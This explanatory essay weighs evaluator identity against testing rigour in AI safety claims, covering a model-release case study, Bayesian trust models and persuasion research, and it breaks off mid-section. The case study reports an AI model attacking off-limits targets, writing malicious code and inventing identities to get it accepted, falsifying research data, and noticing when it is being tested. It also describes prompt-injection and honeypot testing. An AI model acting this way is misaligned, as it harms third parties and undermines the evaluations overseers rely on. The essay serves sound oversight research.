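# Whether evaluator identity outweighs evaluation rigour in making AI safety claims credible

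## What do evaluator identity and evaluation rigour mean for an AI safety claim?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish a statement about a model's risks when they release it. A safety claim is a statement that those risks are absent, low or adequately controlled. Few readers can test such a claim themselves, so they rely on evaluator identity and evaluation rigour. Evaluator identity is who ran the tests or vouches for them, including that body's funding, staff ties to the lab, official standing and reputation. Evaluation rigour is how well the testing could have found a problem if there was one. The two usually occur together, so finding out which one persuades people requires separating their effects.

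### One claim, from the lab to the reader

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. The company's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), made seven points about safety, including that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. A model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Being "better aligned" than its predecessor does not establish that Astra is safe enough, but on a release page the phrase serves as a safety claim.

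OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, by having each model produce the final turn. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). The company also built a "honeypot" test from very hard hacking exercises, with an easier but off-limits target planted nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the off-limits target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what appears to be the same test, and introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

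A fuller account is in the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from outside evaluators. Gray Swan, a firm that makes attack-testing tools, tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages that the model reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, in some cases by writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get it accepted. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour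 by models, had three days for testing. It found little misbehaviour, but Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A reader who reads that far has a claim of better alignment, a government institute's record of simulated attacks, and an evaluator's warning that its own good results prove little. The launch-day summary names none of the three outside testers. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

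Two commentaries on Astra differed in whether they relied on the evaluator's identity or examined the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treated Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, as "third-party verification of a genuine jump" because the ARC Prize Foundation, not OpenAI, ran the benchmark. That score concerns capability rather than safety, but the article clearly inferred credibility from the tester's identity. The LessWrong essay *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* examined the system card's evidence and called several of its claims unjustified, including one about Astra's inability to hide reasoning inside ordinary text. It also raised the suspicion that some of the "better aligned" behaviour was a warning sign.

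### Who vouches for a model, and who pays

In first-party evaluation, the lab pays for its own testing. Its staff know the model best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural conflict of interest, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of its authors work for outside evaluators and so have a stake in more outside evaluation, but the conflict they describe is hard to deny.

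Everything else is third-party evaluation. This includes testing by publicly funded government institutes, such as AISI, which is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off.

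The participating companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Donors have paid part of the cost of independent assessment in general. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls that money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that the labs would pay into.

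Commercial evaluators depend on revenue from customers, who are often the companies they evaluate. Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models, is one of four organisations in the programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Financial auditing has had a similar problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

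Academics, usually funded by grants and university salaries, more often build the benchmarks than judge whether an AI system is safe. OpenAI based its honeypot test on ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, then ran and scored the test itself.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it as well as who pays it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024), a study of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, groups auditors by whether the developer selects *or* pays them. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still needs an invitation to see an unreleased model, and may want to be invited again the next year. Stein and colleagues also say that the most independent bodies can be slower and less flexible than private firms. An evaluator whose identity reassures people about its motives may therefore have less capacity to do the work.

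### What a reader could check

Rigour depends first on depth of access, which limits what an evaluator can find. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Deeper access can include the model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards, training records and conversations with staff. It makes evaluators less likely to miss dangers or raise false alarms. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access.

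An evaluator's access can also shrink after its involvement is made public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo's share of the pilot as six people inside OpenAI for four months. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had cut the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo had been publicly named as part of the programme for weeks while the two organisations still disagreed about what it would be allowed to examine.

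Testing time is easier to check when someone states it. Apollo had three days with Astra, while SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eighteen with the successor model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates access to 26 October, preliminary findings to 30 October, revised versions of the model to 6 November, and the final report to 13 November, four days before public release.

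A safety test is also only useful as evidence if a model can fail it. In SecureBio's test, with OpenAI's biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Sol failed the honeypot test more than half the time. But a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone, and Apollo found that Astra remarked on being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Results can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that uses blind datasets.

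Controls are comparison runs in which the tester changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, to see whether that change affects the result. When AISI reworded its exercise to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's attacks dropped from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Apollo had Astra do a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation, rather than luck, almost certainly made the difference.

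Independent replication means that somebody else repeats the test and gets the same answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Codex comparison without OpenAI's internal records, but outsiders can run HealthBench, a public test of medical answers. OpenAI had to correct Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the runs, and outsiders have a chance of catching that sort of error when the test is public.

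Full reporting covers the methods, the unfavourable results and the limits of the work, though some omissions are defensible. The Canadian AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for maximum transparency but would withhold hazardous details such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are meant to separate defensible omissions from others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions.

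System cards nearly always give outsiders the results and some description of the tests. The Astra card discloses more than most, including Apollo's three days, AISI's run counts and the testers' own caveats. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often omitted methodological detail and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators, and that companies and evaluators seldom published the threat models behind their tests. The contracts that set an evaluator's access are usually confidential. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025 with a reporting standard. Outside readers can do little more than check disclosures in this way, because they can seldom verify what a lab did.

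### Belief, and whether a claim deserves it

Credibility is how far an audience believes a claim, whether or not it should. Reliability is how far a claim or an evaluator deserves belief, measured by how often they turn out to be right. Either can be high while the other is low, so a lab that everybody distrusts may have a perfect record. If OpenAI's count of 34 flags against 73 appeared under AISI's letterhead, many readers would probably find it more convincing, though its accuracy would be the same.

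The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the purposes of outside assessment include building confidence in safety claims and adding methodological independence and expertise. The first purpose concerns credibility and the others concern reliability, and a lab could gain a good deal of one without much of the other.

Credibility also depends on who is judging the claim. The public mostly meets a safety claim in a launch post or a news story, which may include little beyond the tester's name. Policymakers tend to work from summaries and briefings, and can sometimes question the evaluator. Experts can read the model or system card and the technical reports behind it, and a few can rerun a public test. A finding about one of these groups does not automatically apply to the others.

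### What "outweighs" can mean

Suppose readers rate their belief in a safety claim from 0 to 100, and give these averages, which are invented:

| Who ran the test | Three-day test | Three-week test |
|---|---:|---:|
| The lab | 30 | 50 |
| A government institute | 45 | 65 |

Changing the evaluator moves belief by 15 points and changing the length of the test moves it by 20, so rigour outweighs identity. If a one-week test replaces the three-week test, and the ratings in that column are 38 and 53, the effect of rigour drops to 8 points. The effect of identity is still 15 points, so identity now outweighs rigour, even though no reader has changed their mind.

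Suppose a reader's belief in a safety claim is *B* = *a* + *bI* + *cR*, where *I* is the evaluator's identity and *R* is the evaluation's rigour. An experiment compares *b*Δ*I* with *c*Δ*R*, and the experimenter chooses the size of both changes. Identity and rigour share no common unit that would make replacing the lab with a government institute as big a step as adding eighteen days to the evaluation, so no single number can settle which matters more. The model may also need an interaction term, *dIR*, because a trusted name could make readers care more or less about the details of a test.

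A more practical comparison is between a thorough test by the lab and a brief one by the institute. In the table's invented numbers, the lab's test scores slightly higher (50 versus 45). Across real releases, whether identity or rigour accounts for more of the difference in belief depends on what labs disclose. If system cards name the evaluator but omit most of the evidence of rigour, identity will account for more of the difference, even among readers who would have cared about rigour had they seen it.

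### Three ways to measure the effect

In a source-swap experiment, people judge identical content under different author names. A researcher could show everyone the Gray Swan result, a drop from 27.0% to 8.5%, and tell a random half of them that OpenAI had run the test. Any difference in average belief beyond chance would come from the name. The experiment cannot measure the effect of rigour, because rigour is the same in both groups. It also doesn't prove that people ignore quality. A reader may trust Gray Swan more because they assume it tested more rigorously, and that assumption would be part of the measured effect of the name.

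A factorial experiment varies source and quality independently, as in the table above, with each reader seeing one randomly chosen cell. It measures both effects on one scale and shows whether either changes the other. Its weakness is that the result depends on which levels are compared. A researcher who compares a famous institute with an unknown firm, but a good test with one only slightly better, has largely determined the result. Participants also usually read a plain description of the test's quality, whereas readers of a system card would have to find that information themselves, if the card includes it at all.

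Conjoint experiments handle more features at once. People choose between two profiles, such as two models with different evaluators, testing times and levels of access, and the researcher sets every feature at random. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how much a change in one feature, such as from "tested by the lab" to "tested by a government institute", shifts the probability that people choose a profile, averaged over all the other features. Survey researchers have used the design on vaccines, with efficacy and the approving body among the features. The design allows many comparisons from one sample, but the averages still depend on which values of each feature the researcher included and how often each appeared. The side-by-side layout makes every feature equally easy to see, so the results probably overstate the effect of rigour. People can also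 prefer one model's safety claim to another's without believing either.

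## When is it reasonable to let the evaluator's identity count?

Experiments can show how much an evaluator's name changes belief in a safety claim, but not how much it should. Philosophers have long asked the second question about expert opinion in general, and some of them, along with psychologists, have turned it into a calculation.

### Trusting people who know more

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such beliefs can still be rational. A person without the evidence may have good reasons to think that an expert has it, such as the expert's years of systematic inquiry. These reasons support trusting the expert but don't strengthen the case for the claim itself, so a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

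Hardwig thinks that laypeople who insist on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, often because they lack the training to judge or even follow the evidence. Experts are in the same position with most of the results they use. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. Few readers of a system card, and perhaps few contributors to one, could vouch for every result in it.

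But a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig observes that these doubts matter more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments instead of just accepting them. By that reasoning, it is sensible for a minister to ask who paid for a safety test, while a researcher who can rerun the test has less need to ask.

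Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objects that Hardwig makes lay trust look blind when it need not be. A novice choosing between rival experts can look at their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Even a novice who cannot judge the arguments directly can take it as a good sign if one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. Interests are often among the easier things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites cancer-drug research in which 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those with non-profit sponsors.

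Counting experts is less useful than it looks. Suppose that experts X and Y both endorse a claim. Goldman compares how probable that is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the fraction for Y equals 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence. Ten articles that only repeat a lab's claim are therefore no more evidence than the claim itself. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Pure copying does add nothing, but an evaluator that works partly from a lab's data might still catch some of the lab's errors, and Goldman accepts that its agreement is then some evidence.

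Goldman suspects that track records are the best guide. A novice cannot predict an eclipse but can check whether it happens on the predicted day, and someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has a skill. AI evaluations can rarely be checked this way. If an evaluator calls a model safe and nothing goes wrong, the model may still have been dangerous and its users lucky. If an evaluator calls a model dangerous and the lab holds it back, nobody finds out what would have happened.

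### When the argument is in full view

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an expert's standing matters much less once the reader has the expert's whole argument. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing more sensibly believes the geologist. If both then give equally good technical arguments in full, with accurate references, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears.

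True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim because it suggests that a good argument exists, so a reader who already has the argument learns little more from the belief. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Nightfall is a reason to expect slippery pavement, but it gives no further reason to someone who already knows the sprinkler is on.

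For this to work, the reader must be able to follow the argument, and the argument must include everything that convinced the expert. An early commenter, whom Yudkowsky calls Robin, replied that this is rare, since the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate an argument themselves. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, thought giving authority too little credence had become common, because a single flaw can invalidate an argument and a partial check can easily miss it. Yudkowsky also concedes in the essay that a better authority is more likely to know about counter-evidence, which a reader cannot discover from the argument alone.

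Safety claims mostly fall short on completeness. A mathematical proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it, but a test report consists largely of statements about what happened on somebody else's computers. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who may tell a patient either that they have a disease or what their blood test showed. The blood result gives the patient more to reason with, but they still have to trust the doctor's account of it.

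OpenAI's name should count for little in judging Astra's HealthBench score, because outsiders can check it. The name still matters for the Codex comparison, which outsiders cannot check, even to a reader who understands everything in the system card, including the run counts.

### How much a name should move belief

Bayesian probability treats a belief as a probability and updates it with each new report. The update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after the report, so a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio.

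*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, gives a simple model of scientific instruments that may be unreliable. A reliable instrument reports the facts correctly. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the facts are, and the user does not know which kind they have. The same model applies to evaluators of AI models if an unreliable evaluator always reports "safe".

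Suppose a test catches a dangerous AI model with probability *s* and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f* = 0.05. The evaluator reports the result honestly with probability *h*, and otherwise says "safe" regardless. If the AI model is safe, an honest evaluator says so unless the test raises a false alarm, and a dishonest one says so anyway. The probability of a "safe" report is then *h*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*). If the AI model is dangerous, an honest evaluator says "safe" only when the test misses the danger, so the probability is *h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report:

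[*h*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)] / [*h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)] = (1 − *hf*) / (1 − *hs*)

The last column below shows where a "safe" report takes a reader who starts out undecided, at 50%.

| Honesty (*h*) | Detection rate (*s*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the AI model is safe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.03 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.08 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.93 | 66% |
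| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.77 | 64% |

A trusted evaluator whose test misses four dangerous models in ten does slightly better than a half-trusted evaluator whose test misses one in a hundred. Even if the half-trusted evaluator's test missed none (*s* = 1), it would reach only 1.95, because the reader could never rule out that the evaluator would have said "safe" anyway. Hahn and colleagues describe the same limit when they write that a partly reliable source "can change our beliefs only so far".

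This doesn't make identity more important than rigour in general. When false alarms are rare, the ratio depends almost entirely on the product *hs*, the chance that a dangerous model leads to a warning. That chance is 0.54 for the trusted evaluator with the weak test and 0.495 for the half-trusted one with the excellent test, so their ratios are close. A weak test also limits how far trust can raise the ratio. At *s* = 0.6, even a perfectly honest evaluator gets only 2.38.

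Identity and rigour therefore make each other more valuable. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the trusted evaluator's ratio from 2.08 to 5.03, but raises the half-trusted evaluator's only from 1.39 to 1.77. A factorial experiment on undecided readers who reason this way should find that improving the test raises their confidence in a claim more when a trusted body runs it.

Repeating the test does little to overcome distrust. Suppose the half-trusted evaluator runs several independent tests, each with *s* = 0.9, and reports "safe" every time. The combined ratio is 1.88 after two tests, 1.86 after three and 1.60 after ten. It falls because an honest evaluator would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests of a safe model, so an unbroken run of "safe" reports begins to suggest that the evaluator always reports "safe". Bovens and Hartmann found the same effect with instruments,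 where a further positive result from a distrusted instrument can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Adding a second evaluator works better. Two half-trusted evaluators with separate tests, neither influencing the other, give a combined ratio of 1.77 × 1.77, or about 3.14.

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, a speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in *Science* or in a circular email. The source affected ratings more than the strength of the evidence did, though both mattered, and strong evidence from a good source was rated especially convincing.

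The order reversed in their other experiment, in which 120 undergraduates read a text about an energy drink from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. When the text relied on athletes' endorsements, the watchdog changed people's minds more. When it gave test data, the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant. Nobody could check the email's figures, so the formula implies they should have persuaded people less than the watchdog's. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

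### When the evaluator reports danger

Unlike a report of "safe", a report of "dangerous" should count equally however little the reader trusts the evaluator, provided the reader thinks the evaluator has some chance of being honest. A dishonest evaluator in this example never reports danger, so one who does must be honest. The report has probability *hs* if the AI model is dangerous and *hf* if it is safe, so *h* cancels and the ratio in favour of danger is *s*/*f*, or 18 when *s* = 0.9. An undecided reader should therefore become about 95% sure of danger.

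A statement against interest, meaning a report that harms the party making it, is usually easier to believe. Good news lowers trust in the party reporting it. If an undecided reader thinks the evaluator is 50% likely to be honest and *s* = 0.9, a "safe" report lowers that probability to 34%.

A lab's admission that its model misbehaved can therefore be nearly as credible as the same finding from a government institute. Readers have little reason to suspect that OpenAI inflated the 34 serious flags it reported for Astra. They have more reason to wonder whether the true number was higher, because the company benefits from reporting fewer. It also matters whether the admission could hurt the lab, since admitting a trivial fault shows very little about whether the lab would admit a serious one.

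The argument breaks down if the source gains from sounding alarming. A lab might want its product to seem powerful, and an evaluator might depend on donors who worry about AI risk. Suppose a dishonest evaluator says "dangerous" with probability *b*, whatever the test finds. The likelihood ratio for danger becomes

[*hs* + (1 − *h*)*b*] / [*hf* + (1 − *h*)*b*]

With *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, a *b* of only 0.05 cuts the ratio from 18 to 9.5. At *b* = 0.5 the ratio is about 2.5. If the evaluator always sounds the alarm when dishonest, it falls to 1.8, about the same as the ratio for a "safe" report from the habitual reassurer. Before discounting a report because the evaluator has an interest, the reader therefore needs to know which answer that interest favours.

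### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats honesty and the quality of the test as separate, but in practice they are connected. An evaluator that wants a reassuring answer can choose a test that rarely finds problems and report the result truthfully, which would lower *s* rather than *h*. A reader who looks only for lying will miss this, as well as the related problem Goldman describes, where experts' interests distort opinions they sincerely hold.

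The more honest evaluator may also have the weaker test, because a lab usually has the best access to its model and the most to gain from a clean result. In the worked example, an outsider with *h* = 0.9 has to catch about 51% of dangerous models to match a lab with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9. An outsider with only black-box access may not manage that, in which case the reader would do better to rely on the lab, despite trusting it less.

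An evaluator can raise *h* through evidence transparency, which means publishing enough of the underlying evidence for outsiders to reach their own conclusion. False reporting then becomes risky because outsiders can detect it, just as Hardwig says peers can detect a biased colleague. Raising *h* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ratio from 1.77 to 5.03, whereas improving the test from *s* = 0.9 to 0.99 lifts it only to 1.93. A half-trusted lab with a good test therefore gains far more from opening its records than from refining the test. If readers can verify the results completely, *h* is effectively 1 and the ratio becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*), which no longer depends on who the evaluator is, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

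Most readers will never check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust whoever does. Hardwig points out that using one expert to check another extends a layperson's dependence on experts instead of ending it. Published evidence still helps these readers because they need only one competent and honest checker among many, but they have to hear what that checker found.

A harder problem is that the reader has to estimate *h* and may get it wrong. In the worked example, a reader who assumes *h* = 0.9 for an evaluator that deserves 0.5 will end up 83% confident instead of 64%. Merdes and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. One is to compare a source's past reports with known outcomes, which works well for pregnancy tests. The other is to judge a source by how well its reports fit what the reader already believes. For example, someone who is confident that vaccines do not cause autism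 will trust an acquaintance less after hearing them claim otherwise.

Few AI evaluations have known outcomes, so readers will often judge an evaluator by how well its report fits what they already believe. Suppose two readers both give an evaluator an even chance of honesty, and its test has *s* = 0.9. One is 90% sure that the AI model is safe, and the other is 90% sure that it is dangerous. After the same "safe" report, the optimist's trust in the evaluator falls to 46% and the pessimist's to 16%. Both followed the rule correctly, but they now disagree about the evaluator as well as the AI model. Merdes and colleagues compare the Bovens–Hartmann model with a rival that also allows for systematic liars, and conclude that neither solves the problem of how trust gets started.

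### Telling reasonable reliance from bias

Relying on an evaluator's name is reasonable when readers cannot check the evidence themselves and can learn something new from the name about the evaluator's honesty or competence. Relevant information includes the evaluator's track record, financial interests and access to the model. Fame or official status counts only as far as it is a guide to such facts. The evaluator's competence must also be in the relevant field, since a firm with an excellent record in hacking tests may know very little about biological weapons.

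An evaluator's identity should count for less as readers learn more about how the test was done. Once they know how long it ran, what access the testers had and what controls they used, giving a respected institute extra credit for presumably testing well would count the same merit twice. Readers can reasonably keep doubting whether the results were reported honestly until someone can check them.

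Someone who looks into an evaluator's funding only after an unwelcome finding is also biased, even if asking about funding is fair in each case. But it makes sense to treat "safe" and "dangerous" reports differently when the evaluator gains from one of them.

Finding that the name matters in a source-swap experiment is therefore not enough to show bias. Suppose undecided readers estimate a lab's honesty at *h* = 0.5 and a government institute's at *h* = 0.9. If the name on a test with *s* = 0.9 changes from the lab to the institute, their belief in a "safe" report should rise from 64% to 83%. This 19-point rise is reasonable if their estimates of honesty are right. The same rise would be bias among readers who had rerun the test and got the same result.

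## How strongly does the source of a message sway the public?

Psychologists have studied trusted sources for decades, mostly on topics far from AI, and usually find that they make a message more persuasive. The size of the effect depends on whether people care about the topic, what they already think of it and how clear the evidence is.

### The same article under different names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles, each ending with the name of its supposed source. Some booklets attributed an article on atomic submarines to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy. Others attributed the same article to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% rated trustworthy. The researchers had collected these ratings and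 the students' opinions on the articles' topics five days earlier, in what looked like a national survey. After the students read the booklet, the researchers asked for their opinions again without mentioning the sources.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended every session, each of whom read four articles. Trusted sources changed opinion in a net 23.0% of cases and distrusted ones in 6.6%, counting moves towards an article's position minus moves away from it. Although students accepted less from distrusted sources, they learned about as much from them, scoring 81.5% on a quiz about the facts, compared with 84.0% for trusted sources. The effect varied by topic. The net change was 36.0% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

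The source's name also affected how students judged an article's reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, compared with 51.2% when it did not. Prior opinion mattered about as much, since 50.0% of students who had not already agreed thought the conclusion was justified when the source was trusted.

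Four weeks later the difference between the sources had disappeared, as the net change in opinion had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with the source. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish it from a relative sleeper effect, where the gap narrows mainly because the trusted source loses influence.

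The experiment had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s name hurt. The contrast between the two sources was also extreme, and few readers are likely to see an AI lab and a government institute as that far apart.

### Who pays attention to the arguments

Hovland and Weiss varied only the source, whereas *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) independently varied the source, the arguments and how much the outcome mattered to the listener. In the study, 145 University of Missouri students heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students believed the policy might start the next year, and half believed it might start in ten years, after they had left.

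The supposed source was either a high-school class or a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor. The strong arguments relied on statistics and other data, and the weak ones on quotations, opinions and examples, such as that of a friend who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. Scores are standardised, and higher scores mean more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

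| Start date and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students the exam could affect, better arguments raised support by about 1.1 on average and a better source by about 0.1. Among the other students, better arguments raised it by about 0.3 and a better source by 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens.

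The comparison between source and arguments is less even than the table suggests. Students rated the strong arguments 4.4 points better than the weak ones on an 11-point scale, but rated the expert speaker only 1.1 points more qualified than the non-expert. Strong arguments raised the speaker's rated qualifications by more than the expert label did, at 2.7 points, so a good argument can improve the reputation of whoever makes it. The researchers chose strong arguments that had produced favourable thoughts in a pretest, so "strong" here means persuasive. The students could not check the statistics, so the experiment shows that they responded to apparent rigour.

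Some of the evidence is also fragile. The finding that expertise mattered more to uninvolved students only just reached statistical significance. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories reran the same psychology experiments, failed to reproduce a related result, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking hard. Luttrell, Petty and Xu replied that the project had departed from the original procedure in ways that could hide the effect, and they obtained the effect with a revised version.

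### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo explain the pattern with the elaboration likelihood model, where elaboration means thinking about a message's content. On the central route, people weigh the arguments and are persuaded if they find them strong. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise and give the arguments little thought. Weighing arguments takes effort, so people do it only when they are motivated and able to.

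The psychologist Shelly Chaiken independently developed the heuristic-systematic model, which also describes when people stop thinking. According to *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012), people prefer less effort, so they begin with a rule of thumb, or heuristic, such as "experts know best". If this makes them as confident in a conclusion as they want to be, they stop there. If not, they examine the content, which the model calls systematic processing, until they are confident enough or run out of time or knowledge.

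A person who reads in the news that a government institute tested a new AI model may already be as confident in the model as they want to be. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy it would want more confidence, and so has a reason to read the system card. But a manager who cannot understand the card may have to rely on the institute's name, despite caring a great deal about whether the model is safe.

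People sometimes want to protect an existing belief rather than find an accurate answer. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call this defence motivation and say that it leads people to pick whichever rule suits the belief. For example, someone may decide that experts know best when an expert agrees with them, and that outsiders cannot be trusted when an outsider disagrees.

Cues other than names can also sway people. Chaiken (1980) found that involved students responded to the number of arguments, while uninvolved students responded to whether the speaker was likeable. Petty and colleagues objected that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so they put eight in each of their own messages. A long system card, or one that lists many outside testers, could also reassure people who never look at what the tests found.

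The two models differ on whether both kinds of thinking can happen at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treats its routes as mutually exclusive, while their own model allows a source's name to sway someone who is also examining the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division and argue for a single route in which names and arguments both count as evidence, as in the Bayesian formula.

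### When the evidence is mixed

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) tested whether a source's name can change how people read evidence they are examining carefully. Participants read a favourable description of a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. It came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by Kmart, a discount chain. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture.

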